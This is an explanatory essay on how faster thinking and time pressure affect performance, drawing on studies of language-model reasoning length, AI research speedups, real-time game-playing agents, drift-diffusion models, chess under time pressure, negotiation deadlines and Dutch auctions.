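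Gema and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning length in two ways. They told the model how much to reason, and they separately collected five answers to each question and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones. In the second test, when a question contained five distractions, the accuracy of DeepSeek's R1 fell from 70 percent in its shortest answers to 30 percent in its longest. The extra reasoning may not have caused the mistakes, because a model that has gone wrong may also write more. R1 did not show the same fall when the researchers set the amount of reasoning. Claude Opus 4 provides stronger evidence that extra reasoning can cause mistakes, because its accuracy fell in both tests.

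Longer reasoning did little harm on standard arithmetic tests. But it hurt some models when they predicted grades from several pieces of information, because they began to rely on details that seemed relevant but weren't. Giving them a few worked examples mostly solved the problem.

Training can also help. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes models that answer questions about sound recordings. Without training in how to reason, a model's accuracy fell sharply when it reasoned for longer. After training that rewarded good reasoning and penalised unnecessary reasoning, accuracy rose to a peak of 77.1 percent at only 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning.

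These experiments used models from 2025, so newer models may not make the same mistakes. Even for the older models, the results don't mean that a faster mind would do worse than an otherwise identical slower one, because the faster mind could stop after the same amount of thinking and have time left over. Extra time hurts only when a mind keeps thinking after it should have stopped, much as the fast trading programs in the Wuhan experiment kept lowering their prices when they could have waited.

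### A company with one week

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland consider how much research as a whole would speed up if researchers thought faster. They start with the opposite case, an AI company whose researchers have only a week to do what an ordinary company has a year for. Then they imagine a company whose researchers are AI systems that think 50 times faster than people, and so get 50 years of subjective time in one calendar year.

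| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median for a leading AI company | The usual mix | Like the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

The companies have different numbers of chips, so that each has the same total computing power, about 10 million chips running for a year. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieved. If so, he argues, AutomatedCorp should be at least ten times as productive as NormalCorp, and his best guess is about 20 times. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would be badly held back but AutomatedCorp would hardly be ahead would need to explain why extra speed stops helping at just the speed today's researchers work.

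Greenblatt and Lifland consider several explanations. A week may be too short to start a project properly, which would make SlowCorp look worse than its speed alone would. Large workforces also have trouble dividing up work, but the two allow for this by giving AutomatedCorp 50 times as many people as NormalCorp but cutting SlowCorp's staff only by a factor of five.

Another explanation is that companies already balance their spending on researchers and chips. A farmer would grow much less wheat with a hundredth of the usual water, but not much more with a hundred times as much. Greenblatt doubts this matters much in AI, because researchers now have over ten million times as much computing power as they did about twelve years ago, and he doesn't think progress has depended on a narrow balance between researchers and chips.

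A commenter objected that researchers may be limited by how many large experiments they can run, rather than by computing power in general. The largest models have grown as chips have improved, so companies still can't run many experiments at that scale. Greenblatt replied that AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller model and run many experiments close to its size, and the commenter agreed this was plausible. They disagreed more about whether lessons from small experiments carry over to much larger models. Greenblatt tentatively expected them to, while the commenter doubted that researchers could have developed reasoning models by experimenting only on models as small as OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019.

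The thought experiment is a good challenge to the assumption that faster researchers would make little difference, but its numbers are guesses. It also changes the speed, number and quality of the researchers at once, so the 20-fold gain can't be credited to speed alone. By Amdahl's law, researchers who thought 50 times faster but were otherwise unchanged would speed up the work 20-fold if thinking had taken up about 97 percent of the time. A company could test part of the argument by giving one team a tenth of the usual time and ten times as many chips, and comparing its results with those of a similar team on a normal schedule.

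## Machines in contests that do not pause

A chess player uses up clock time by thinking, but the position on the board stays the same. In a fighting game or a drone race, a player who takes a second to respond is acting on information that is a second old. The opponent may have moved, fired or flown past in the meantime. In contests like these, speed helps in the third way, by letting a player answer in time.

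Delaying one player's responses without changing its judgement is a good way to measure how much fast reactions contribute to winning. If a champion then plays like an average player, its speed explained most of its success.

### Game programs with human reactions

When programs began to beat people at fast video games, many players objected that the machines had won by reflexes. Several research groups therefore tested programs with slower reactions.

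In *Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games*, Jaderberg and colleagues (2019) trained agents to play capture the flag, a game in which two teams try to carry off each other's flag, in the shooter Quake III Arena. The agents beat strong human players, but they also reacted faster and aimed better. The researchers then trained agents that saw everything 267 milliseconds late, a delay similar to a human player's. Strong human players still won only 21 percent of their games against these delayed agents. Most of the agents' advantage must have come from something other than reflexes, such as knowing when to defend and when to follow a teammate.

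Reflexes mattered more in Super Smash Bros. Melee, a fighting game. An early program with a reaction time of about 33 milliseconds had beaten highly ranked players. In *At Human Speed*, Firoiu and colleagues (2018) trained programs with a human reaction time and found that the performance of standard methods dropped quickly. They then added a neural network that predicts the current state of the game from the delayed state the program sees, and the slowed program could compete with professionals.

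Prediction helps because much of what happens in a fifth of a second is already determined, such as roughly where a character in mid-air will land. The delay probably did more harm here than in Quake because a fight consists mostly of attacks and responses, as in fencing, while capture the flag also rewards good decisions about where to go.

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, took about 350 milliseconds on average to respond when it won ten games out of ten against two professionals. Critics pointed out that it could give bursts of commands faster and more precisely than any person. DeepMind limited a later version to 22 distinct actions in five seconds. This version observed the game only once every 370 milliseconds on average and took about 110 milliseconds to process each observation. It still ranked above 99.8 percent of active players.

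In 2018 OpenAI raised the reaction time of OpenAI Five, its program for playing the team game Dota 2, from 80 to 200 milliseconds. OpenAI saw no sign that the program played differently, and said the program's strength came more from teamwork than from reflexes. The next year the program beat the reigning world champions 2–0.

These delays didn't make the contests completely fair. OpenAI Five received the position and health of every visible unit directly from the game, while a person has to find them on the screen. So even with a delay as long as a person's, a program may get more information than a person does in the same time.

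### Drones and table tennis

In 2023 Kaufmann and colleagues described Swift, a racing drone that flies itself, in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*. Swift took about 40 milliseconds to turn sensor readings into a command, while expert human pilots take about 220. It raced three human champions, who flew identical drones using video from an onboard camera, and won 15 of 25 races.

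Swift responded 5.5 times as quickly as the human pilots and won 60 percent of its races against them, which is an edge but far from a decisive advantage. Faster reactions may not fully explain that edge, since Swift also flew tighter turns and set the fastest time. Most of its losses came from collisions with a gate or the other drone, and it lost only two races because it was slower than the human pilot.

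In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology won a competition in Abu Dhabi and beat three former champions of the Drone Racing League. It flew at up to 95.8 kilometres an hour, using a single camera and an onboard computer. Nobody slowed the machine down in either of these contests to see how much of its lead would remain.

Table tennis has been harder for machines. A robot arm built by Google DeepMind won 13 of 29 matches against people in 2024. It beat all the beginners but lost every match against the most advanced players. Its designers said its delay in reacting was one reason it struggled with fast balls. As in the fencing example, faster thinking would not speed up the camera or the motors.

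### One model with four delays

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ROAR*, built a shooting game for AI models that can read text and images. In its competitive version, four characters fight in an arena that slowly fills with poison, and a player's score depends on how many opponents it defeats and how long it survives:

score = 0.75 × (opponents defeated ÷ 3) + 0.25 × (share of the game survived)

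To isolate the effect of delay, Wang and colleagues held each answer from one model, Qwen 3.5 27B, for a fixed time before sending it to the game. Its opponents were simple programs that follow written rules and respond almost instantly. The game advanced four times a second, whether or not the model had answered. In the table, the last two columns also include games between teams of two.

| Added delay | Typical response time | Score | Opponents defeated | Time survived |
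|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 seconds | 0.38 | 0.63 | 242 seconds |
| 0.25 seconds | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 226 |
| 1 second | 1.21 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 195 |
| 3 seconds | 3.21 | 0.16 | 0 | 136 |

Adding a quarter of a second of delay lowered the model's score by only about a tenth. With a full second added, it responded about six times as slowly as before and defeated 87 percent fewer opponents. With three seconds added, it defeated none, and all its points came from staying alive. Performance fell most sharply between delays of half a second and one and a quarter seconds, presumably because by then most targets had moved out of the way. This resembles the threshold in the fencing example, though the drop is more gradual.

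The model's judgement was the same throughout, so this is strong evidence that delay alone can turn a good player into a poor one. But part of the loss comes from a rule of the game, under which each answer controls the character for a single step and the character then stands still until the next answer arrives. A person with slow reactions can keep running while deciding where to go. The model had a new action ready for 74 percent of the steps with no added delay, but for only 8 percent with three seconds added.

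### Rankings with the game paused and running

Most tests of language models in games pause the game while the model thinks. Wang and colleagues compared five models, without extended reasoning, in a game that paused and in the same game running continuously, advancing every 250 or every 40 milliseconds. The scores below are from the competitive version, where four different models played in each match.

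| Model | Typical response time | Paused | 250 milliseconds | 40 milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.24 seconds | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.46 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.86 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

The two best models did much worse when the clock kept running. Across all versions of the game, GPT-5.4 hit a target with 54 percent of its shots when the game paused and with 7 percent at the fastest setting. The weaker models scored slightly more than they had in the paused game, probably because their strongest opponents had become less dangerous.

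Yet the order stayed the same. Gemini took 50 times as long to answer as Gemma but still scored almost five times as much at the fastest setting. Gemma answered within a fifteenth of a second but hit nothing at any speed setting.

The order did change in a second tournament, which included one of the rule-following programs. With the game paused, that program scored 0.25, behind Qwen 3.5 27B at 0.45 and Gemma 4 31B at 0.43. At the fastest setting, the program scored 0.31 and the two models each scored 0.25. The program plays much better than the small models, so it could take advantage of the larger models' delay.

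Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scaling*, found that the ranking of language models changed when a game no longer paused for them to think. Two models commanded equal armies on a map that each could see only in part. When they took turns and could think as long as they liked, the models that reasoned at length did best. Kimi K2 Thinking won all its games, while Kimi K2 Instruct, which answers without long reasoning, won 14 percent. In real time, long reasoning often became a handicap, and the faster models did better.

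In *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied the same trade-off in a simulated trading market and the fighting game Street Fighter. Their method chooses a model's size and arithmetic precision to suit the task. Lower precision makes a model faster but its answers somewhat worse. The method improved the win rate in Street Fighter by up to 80 percent and the daily return in the market by up to 26.5 percent. The best balance differed between the two tasks, so the fastest possible model isn't always the best choice.

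### Nineteen seconds to decide

*The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a much slower model. The paper tests models on six kinds of single-player game, including Mario, Snake and Tetris. A model reads a description of the game and chooses from a list of legal actions. While it decides, the game continues with its last action in force, so Mario keeps running in the same direction. A score of 100 means reaching a fixed target, such as 85 pieces of food in Snake.

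GPT-6.1-sol, a model that reasons before it answers, took about 19 seconds per response. Jev, a model that scores a list of options instead of writing an answer, took about half a second. GPT-6.1-sol did better than Jev in five of the six games when they paused for each response, but when the games kept running, it averaged 1.51 points to Jev's 13.51.

In one recorded game of Snake, the snake moved every 667 milliseconds. An answer that takes 19 seconds arrives about 28 moves late, by which time the snake has usually hit something. In the same game, even a response that took only 824 milliseconds came too late. It called for a left turn that had been safe when the model was asked, but the snake had since moved down, and the turn led to its death.

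Pan and colleagues also ran the games at 1.5 and 2 times their normal speed. For the player, doubling the game's speed is much like thinking half as fast. Scores generally fell, though not in every game. At moderate speeds, scores in the flapping-bird game changed less, perhaps because a model could plan several flaps in advance.

Among the quicker models, StartLux 27B had the best average score, 16.62, with a response time of 0.82 seconds. A version of Jev responded in 0.25 seconds but scored 7.42. Once a model can answer within about a second, choosing better actions seems to matter more in these games than answering half a second sooner.

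The comparison is limited because the two models differ in much more than speed. GPT-6.1-sol also ran at a medium reasoning setting, so it might have done better by thinking less. A running clock can ruin a strong reasoner's performance even in these games, which have no rival player, but we can't tell from the results how it would do against an opponent who was also slow.

### Worlds that barely change

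In some tasks, slow answers do little harm even when nothing pauses. Wang and colleagues added a running clock to two existing tests in which four agents cooperate, one about building in Minecraft and one about cooking. They ran Gemini 3.1 Pro, which took about three seconds to answer, at the fastest setting. Its success rate fell only from 45 to 40 percent in the building tasks and stayed at 55 percent in the cooking tasks. In the cooperative version of the shooting game, its success rate fell from 70 to 5 percent.

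A half-built wall is still there three seconds later, and so is an onion on a counter. In the shooting game, automatic guns fire at any character that stands in range. The value of a quick answer therefore depends on how much the situation changes before the answer arrives:

change before the action = response latency × rate at which the situation changes

The rate includes only changes that matter to the decision. Clouds moving over the Minecraft world don't make a building plan worse.

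### A fast player with a slow adviser

One way to get both quick reactions and good planning is to combine a fast model with a slow one. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) tried this in three games in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*. In Freeway the player crosses a busy road, in Snake it eats apples that soon disappear, and in Overcooked it cooks with a partner. They measured time in tokens so the results wouldn't depend on the hardware. The game advanced each time the model could have written another 32,000 tokens in the slowest setting, or 4,000 in the fastest.

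The slow player was DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, which wrote a plan for several moves and then carried it out. It scored 0.92 out of 1 in the slowest setting but 0.05 in the fastest. It was often still reasoning about an old position after the snake had moved.

The fast player, DeepSeek's V3, chose a new action at every step without long reasoning. It kept up with the game, but its score fell from 0.89 on easy levels to 0.15 on hard ones. In one game of Snake, it went for the nearest apple and had no way out three moves later.

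Wen and colleagues then ran the two models together in a system called AgileThinker. The slow model reasons without interruption. Near the end of each step, the fast model receives the current position and the slow model's reasoning so far, then chooses an action. In the snake example, the slow model was reasoning about an outdated position, but its warning about the trap was still correct, and the fast model used it to choose a safer apple.

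The pair scored 0.90 in the slowest setting and 0.58 in the fastest, so its score fell about 60 percent less than the slow model's. On hard levels, it scored 0.50 against the fast model's 0.15. The fast model needs enough time to use the advice, and it did badly with only 500 of the 8,000 tokens in each step. The best share was about 5,000 tokens in Freeway and 2,000 in the other two games.

A test with a real clock gave similar results:

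| Player | Freeway | Snake | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast model alone | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Slow model alone | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Both together | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.89 |

However, the games in this test advanced only once every six minutes. That gave the models time to write about 8,000 tokens, but a person could easily keep up with Snake at that pace. At the 750 tokens a second of OpenAI's Ultrafast mode, writing that much would take about 11 seconds, which is still very slow for Snake. The method also requires the fast model to read the slow one's reasoning as it is written, and Wen and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't provide this reasoning.

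Extra help can also hurt a player if it slows the player down. Wang and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a memory and several rounds of reasoning before each action. This improved its play in the paused cooperative game but raised its response time from 3.2 to 5.9 seconds, and at the fastest setting the model did worse with the help than without it. The small Qwen model's response time also almost doubled, but only to 0.19 seconds, and its score in the 250-millisecond game rose from 0 to 0.05.

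Letting one copy of Gemini control all four characters had a similar effect. It coordinated them better in the paused game, but each decision took about one and a half times as long. At the fastest setting, the better coordination brought little or no gain.

### Advice before the game

Pan and colleagues avoid this delay by having the slow model work between games. GPT-6.1-sol studies recordings of Jev's failures, returns to saved moments and tries other actions while the game is paused. It then writes short instructions, such as releasing the jump button before jumping again. Jev tests draft instructions in running games, and the researchers keep a new version only if it improves the score on separate games. Jev acts alone in the final test.

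Two rounds of this raised Jev's average from 13.51 to 24.19, with gains in all six games. Thinking done beforehand replaced some of the thinking needed during play, as with the Hex programs that needed less search after more training. Practice by the teacher and practice by Jev both seem to matter. After one round, Jev averaged 13.08 with instructions based only on recordings, slightly below where it started, 14.14 with practice by the teacher alone, 13.07 with practice by Jev alone, and 19.35 with both. The amount of practice varied, so some of that difference may come from the extra attempts.

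The instructions also helped models that had not helped write them. StartLux 4B improved from 12.22 to 25.05, although about four fifths of that gain came from one obstacle game, in which its score rose from 2 to 65. StartLux 27B improved on average but got worse in two games, including Tetris, where it had been the best of all the models.

Even after this coaching, Jev got less than a quarter of the way to the targets on average. The method also needs a game that the teacher can pause, save and try again. A drone team can practise in a simulator, but nobody can rewind a real negotiation to see what a different answer would have done. Pan and colleagues tested the instructions only on new levels of the same six games, so we don't know whether any of them would help in an unfamiliar contest.

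### Learning when to stop thinking

A single model could also learn to judge how long to think. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with 4 billion parameters to play Snake and Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road full of cars.

The training differs from the usual kind in three ways. The game keeps running while the model reasons, so the model learns that reasoning for a long time can get the frog killed. The model also receives each new position while it is reasoning and can revise its decision before acting. Finally, training starts with a slow game and speeds it up in stages.

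They compared this with two simpler approaches. One model trained on a paused game, and another had to act at every step, even if it had not finished reasoning. The table shows how often each model won a version of Frogger that it had not practised, in which the frog has to cross the road and come back. The game advanced after every 400 tokens at its slowest and after every 50 at its fastest, which is enough for only a sentence or two of reasoning.

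| Training | Won at 400 tokens | Won at 50 tokens | How it lost at 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paused game | 49.2% | 0% | Always while still thinking |
| Must act at every step | 97.2% | 24.2% | Always through a bad decision |
| Learns when to stop | 94.6% | 69.3% | 19.0% while thinking, 11.7% through a bad decision |

The model trained on the paused game lost only when a car hit the frog before the model had finished thinking, never through a bad decision. The model that had to act at every step was never late, but it often moved into traffic. The third model made some mistakes of both kinds, but it won far more often than the other two when time was short.

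In Snake, practising in a game that kept running made the biggest difference. At the fastest setting, it raised the score on familiar tasks from 0.02 to 0.55. Seeing new positions during reasoning brought the score to 0.60, and speeding up the game in stages brought it to 0.85. On an unfamiliar task, the scores after the same three steps were 0.52, 0.57 and 0.60, so speeding up the game in stages helped much less.

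Schneider and colleagues also tested AgileThinker with their small model. It averaged only 18 percent of the available reward on unfamiliar tasks, compared with 83 percent for the model that had learned when to stop. Wen and colleagues used much larger models and allowed at least ten times as many tokens per step, so this doesn't refute their results. But it does suggest that help from a fast model can't do much for a slow model trained in environments that pause while it thinks.

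The new method also has limits. It worked in two simple games with one small model, and the tests again measured time in tokens rather than seconds. The model played at the same speed it had reached by the end of training, so it might do less well if the pace changed suddenly. Training also began with the game slowed down, which wouldn't be possible with real traffic.

### Players trained at one speed

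The paused-game model's collapse supports an objection to many experiments that slow a player down. A player learns habits that suit its reaction time, so an added delay leaves it with the wrong habits as well as less speed. A footballer whose legs suddenly became slower would play badly at first, but might improve after a season of learning better positioning.

Adding a delay after training may make speed look more valuable than it is. Wang and colleagues told their models that the game would continue while they reasoned, but the Qwen model had no chance to practise with a three-second delay. In Quake III, the agents trained with their delay from the start and kept most of their advantage. However, that delay was only about a quarter of a second, and a similar delay also did little harm to the Qwen model, which hadn't trained with one. A fairer test would be to train separate copies of one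 model with delays of a quarter of a second, one second and three seconds, then have them play each other.

The objection applies to some players more than others. Wang and colleagues trained the small Gemma model for 30,000 steps in a paused, single-player version of their shooting game, and its score there rose from 0.06 to 0.17. Its score in the running game rose from zero to 0.14 at 250 milliseconds and 0.08 at 40 milliseconds. Gemma answers in less than a tenth of a second and doesn't reason first, so training in the paused game couldn't teach it to think for too long.

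## How time pressure changes human performance

A researcher can test how much speed helps a game-playing program by delaying its answers. Slowing a person's thinking without changing anything else is harder, so most experiments on people shorten the deadline instead. Time pressure means a deadline shorter than the time someone would choose to take. A faster rival, a chess clock or an experimenter can cause it.

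### Evidence and a threshold

People who hurry tend to make more mistakes, which psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off. The best-known explanation is the drift-diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff applied to human decisions in 1978. Suppose someone watches a cloud of moving dots and has to say whether most of them are going left or right. Each moment brings a little noisy evidence, which on average points towards the correct answer. The person keeps a running total of this evidence, starting from zero, and answers "right" when the total reaches a or "left" when it reaches −a.

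So a is the threshold, or how much evidence the person wants before answering. The drift rate v is the average evidence gained per second, and s² is the noise, measured as the variance added per second:

accuracy = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2av ÷ s²))

mean decision time = (a ÷ v) × (2 × accuracy − 1)

With v and s both equal to 1, a careful person with a threshold of 2 is right 98.2 percent of the time and takes 1.93 seconds on average. A hasty person with a threshold of 1 averages 0.76 seconds but is right only 88.1 percent of the time. Halving the threshold cuts the average time by about 60 percent and makes mistakes almost seven times as common.

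Haste can still be the better policy. If each correct answer earns a point and mistakes carry no penalty, the hasty person earns 1.16 points a second and the careful one 0.51. If each mistake loses ten points, the careful person still comes out ahead, while the hasty one loses 0.31 points per answer.

### The same decision, ten times faster

Now take a mind in which everything happens k times faster. It gains evidence k times as fast, but it also picks up noise k times as fast, so v becomes kv and s² becomes ks². In the formula for accuracy, the two changes cancel out:

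2a(kv) ÷ (ks²) = 2av ÷ s²

Accuracy stays the same, and the mean decision time is divided by k, becoming a ÷ (kv) × (2 × accuracy − 1). If only the drift rate increased, accuracy would also rise, and the comparison would mix speed with quality of thought.

| Mind | Threshold | Mistakes | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful person | 2 | 1 in 56 | 1.93 seconds |
| Hasty person | 1 | 1 in 8 | 0.76 seconds |
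| Ten times faster, equally careful | 2 | 1 in 56 | 0.19 seconds |
| Ten times faster, taking as long as the hasty person | 7.6 | 1 in 4 million | 0.76 seconds |

The faster mind can answer first without being any less careful, or take the same time and make almost no mistakes.

The last row is too optimistic for most real decisions. If the noise comes from the dots themselves, which still move at their usual pace, a faster mind has to wait for more dots. Some mistakes don't come from noise. In fuller versions of the model, the drift rate varies from question to question and sometimes points the wrong way, so extra time only makes the person surer of a wrong answer. The model also describes quick choices between two options much better than it describes planning a chess attack.

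### Guessing what others will guess

In a contest, a good decision often depends on what the other players will do. Economists study this with the beauty-contest game. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to, say, 70 percent of the average wins. If you expect the others to average 50, you should pick about 35. If you expect them to work that out too, you should pick about 25, and so on down to zero, the game's only equilibrium. Players usually start well above zero and approach it with experience.

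In *Time is money*, Kocher and Sutter (2006) had people play a modified version of this game under low and high time pressure, with a 15-second limit in the high-pressure condition. Under high pressure, choices approached the equilibrium more slowly and players earned less. But when the hurried players' pay also depended on how quickly they decided, they decided significantly faster and no less well. Kocher and Sutter suggest that the chance of earning considerably more made people concentrate harder (quoted in Decision Science News). If so, people can decide somewhat faster than they usually do, and a person facing a slightly faster rival might keep up for a while by trying harder.

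Lindner and Sutter (2013) used a different game, in which each of two players asks for a sum from 11 to 20 and receives it. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other also gets a bonus of 20. Someone who expects a request of 20 should therefore ask for 19, someone who expects 19 should ask for 18, and each further step takes more reasoning about the other player. Players given 15 seconds to read the instructions and decide made fewer sophisticated choices, although as a group they came closer to the game's equilibrium.

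The second result does not necessarily show that players understood the game better. In equilibrium, players choose at random among the numbers from 15 to 20, picking 15 or 16 half the time. People who choose more or less on impulse could also come closer to that pattern.

These experiments are weaker evidence about speed in contests than they seem, because every player had the same deadline. Gill and Prowse (2022) point out in *Strategic Complexity and the Value of Thinking* that a person may play differently not only because they are rushed but also because they expect the others to be. A more useful experiment would give one player in each group 15 seconds and the others 90, and measure how often the hurried player wins.

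### Why long thought often goes with bad results

Gill and Prowse studied 780 students in 260 groups of three, who played the beauty contest ten times with the same opponents for a prize of six dollars a round. The limit of 90 seconds per choice wasn't tight. Students took 27 seconds on average and made about a quarter of their choices within three seconds.

Students who thought for longer on average did better and chose lower numbers. Each extra minute was associated with a win rate 6 percentage points higher and earnings 38 cents higher per round. Thinking time had no significant relationship with scores on a test of reasoning ability, so the slower students were not simply cleverer.

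But when Gill and Prowse compared each student only with themselves, in rounds that followed similar results, they found the opposite. A student who took a minute longer than usual was about 6 percentage points less likely to win. Few students took that much longer, and ten extra seconds would correspond to a drop of about 1 percentage point.

The drift-diffusion model shows how this can happen even if extra thinking does no harm. With the threshold fixed at 1, a person takes 0.48 seconds on average to answer an easy question with a drift rate of 2, and gets it right 98 percent of the time. On a hard question with a drift rate of 0.5, the person takes 0.92 seconds on average and is right only 73 percent of the time. The slow answers are worse because people are slow on the questions they find hard. Gill and Prowse warn that their result doesn't mean people would do better if made to think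 for less time.

An experiment by Agranov and colleagues, which Gill and Prowse cite, comes closer to isolating the effect of time. It recorded each player's choice at several points while they were still thinking, and paid them so that every provisional choice counted. The more sophisticated players chose lower numbers the longer they thought.

People also differ in how they use their time. About 63 percent of the students thought for much longer in complicated situations, such as after winning with the middle number of the three. The other 37 percent hardly changed how long they thought. A tight deadline would probably hurt the first group more, since they would have used the extra time.

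### Grandmasters in a hurry

Much of the evidence on how time pressure affects experts comes from chess. Chabris and Hearst (2003) compared games between the same top grandmasters at different speeds. The slow games allowed about three minutes a move, and the rapid games, taken from six years of a tournament in Monaco, allowed less than 30 seconds. A computer counted a move as a blunder if it was at least 1.5 pawns worse than the best one available.

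| Type of game | Blunders per 1,000 moves |
|---|---|
| Slow | 5.02 |
| Rapid | 6.85 |
| Rapid, without seeing the board | 7.63 |

At 40 moves a game, a player would blunder about once every five slow games, or once every three and a half rapid games. Playing without seeing the board made no reliable difference beyond the effect of speed, though the players may have compensated by choosing safer positions.

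When grandmasters had less than a sixth of the time, their blunder rate rose by 36.5 percent, or about 13 percent for each halving. Chabris and Hearst called this loss substantial, but Gobet, who reports their figures, disagrees. He argues that if grandmasters relied mainly on searching through possible moves, such a large cut should have hurt them much more. But he also notes that the computer detected only gross mistakes, and that games at this level are more often lost through small errors that add up. The blunder rate may therefore understate how much faster play hurt them.

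Positions also tend to be different by the time players run short of time, so the effect of time pressure is hard to separate from the effect of the position. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) addresses this problem with a program trained to imitate human players of various strengths, taking their clocks into account. In its data from online games, the average move worsened a player's position by the equivalent of 0.60 pawns when the player had plenty of time and 1.36 pawns when time was critically short.

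The researchers then took more than 183,000 positions in which the human player was in time trouble, and changed only the clock time given to the program. In the most urgent positions, people blundered on 11.6 percent of moves. In the same positions, the program blundered on 11.4 percent of moves with the true clock and 9.0 percent with a comfortable one. This suggests that the shortage of time raised the blunder rate by about a quarter, and that difficult positions account for much of the rest. The estimate depends on how well the program imitates what people would have done with more time, which nobody can check directly.

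An earlier study of online games, *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016), also found that the position mattered more than the time available. A small increase in the number of opportunities to blunder raised the blunder rate by more than a large increase in available time could lower it. Players who spent longer on a move blundered more often, much as the students in the beauty contest won less often when they thought for longer than usual.

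*Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022), which examines more than 80,000 professional chess moves, treats moves 30 to 39 as the phase of greatest time pressure, because players receive more time at move 40. It describes each move as a decision about when to stop thinking. A minute spent on move 15 is no longer available at move 38, so even a player with an hour left has a reason to hurry.

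### Whether experts lose less

If experts recognise good moves almost at once, their play should suffer less than beginners' when time is short. *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* (Burns, 2004) examined three sets of blitz chess tournaments, with five minutes for the whole game, less than 5 percent of the normal time. Blitz results accounted for up to 81 percent of the variation in players' ratings, a correlation of 0.9. Burns concluded that fast processes such as recognition explain most of the difference between strong and weak players.

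This impressive correlation shows only that the order of the players stays much the same. If every player became 300 points weaker in blitz, the correlation would be perfect even though everyone was playing far worse. An article in the *Journal of Expertise* also disputes the assumption that blitz leaves no time for calculation. It cites Chang and Lane (2016), who found that players make most moves very quickly and save a considerable part of the clock for the moves that matter most.

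Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007), in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, tested how well differences in skill predict results as games get faster. They used world championship matches and games from an online server with players of many strengths. In both, ratings predicted the winner less well when players had less time. They conclude that slow processes such as search are at least as important for strong players as for weak ones. They also dispute the idea that Kasparov lost little strength when he played several opponents at once, noting that a drop of 100 rating points would have taken him from first to about tenth place in the world.

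Suppose that one player is 200 points stronger than another in a slow game and so expects to score 76 percent. If faster play reduced the effective difference to 150 points, the stronger player would expect to score 70 percent. The weaker side in a contest might therefore prefer faster play, provided that both sides have to speed up.

More recent evidence gives some support to the idea that experts' performance suffers less under time pressure. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess*, analysed about 25,000 moves from two positions that recurred in online games. In one, the move that looked best at a glance was the best move. In the other, looking ahead revealed a different move that raised the chance of winning by about 15 percentage points. The time limits ranged from one minute for the whole game to 15 minutes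 plus ten seconds a move.

More time improved moves only in the second position, where the gain soon levelled off. The weaker players improved a lot with longer time limits. The stronger ones also improved, but they already played quite well at the shortest limit.

These results are compatible with those of van Harreveld and colleagues. A strong player may lose less quality than a weak one in an ordinary position and still win fewer fast games, because one blunder can throw away an advantage built over 30 good moves. Two positions are also too few to settle the question, and strong players may have seen a position before if it appears thousands of times. It seems that experts usually keep more of their ability under pressure, but that pressure still makes the result depend more on luck.

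Kuperwajs and colleagues mention an experiment with a simpler board game, in which players tried to get four pieces in a row. Players with longer time limits planned further ahead but didn't play any better, possibly because they also overlooked more.

### A deadline that binds both sides

People often worry that a deadline weakens their position in a negotiation. In experiments published in 2004, the psychologist Don Moore found that negotiators tended to focus on how a deadline constrained them and forget that it constrained the other side too. If one side has to leave at five o'clock, the talks end then for both. Many negotiators wanted to keep their deadline secret, but those who revealed it generally did better.

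For example, a seller might ask £11,000 for a boat at four o'clock, while a buyer offers £8,000. The seller has to leave at five and plans to come down steadily to £9,000 by then. The buyer plans to go up steadily to £10,000, but thinks they have until six. They meet at £9,000 at five o'clock. If the seller mentions the deadline at the start, the buyer hurries too, raising the offer twice as fast, and they meet at £9,500 at a quarter to five.

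The same deadline would bind a buyer who thought ten times faster. This buyer would have ten subjective hours to prepare arguments and study the seller's replies, which could be an advantage, but would still lose the boat without a deal by five. By contrast, if only the seller is paying for a hotel while the talks continue, delay hurts the seller and the buyer can take longer.

### The speed of a falling price

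In a Dutch auction, the price starts high and falls step by step until someone buys. In standard theory, how fast the price falls shouldn't matter, and the auction should raise the same amount as a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder pays their own bid. In both, bidders have to choose a price without knowing what the others would pay.

Katok and Kwasnica (2007), in *Time is money*, found that the speed of the clock in laboratory Dutch auctions affected how much the seller earned. The seller earned significantly less than from sealed bids when the clock was fast, but more when it was slow enough. Katok and Kwasnica explain this by impatience. On a slow clock, bidders accept a higher price rather than wait for it to fall further.

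Suppose the price falls by £1 at each step, and a bidder values their time at £12 an hour. If a step lasts one second, waiting for it costs the bidder a third of a penny. If a step lasts 30 seconds, waiting costs 10p, so the bidder has more reason to buy now.

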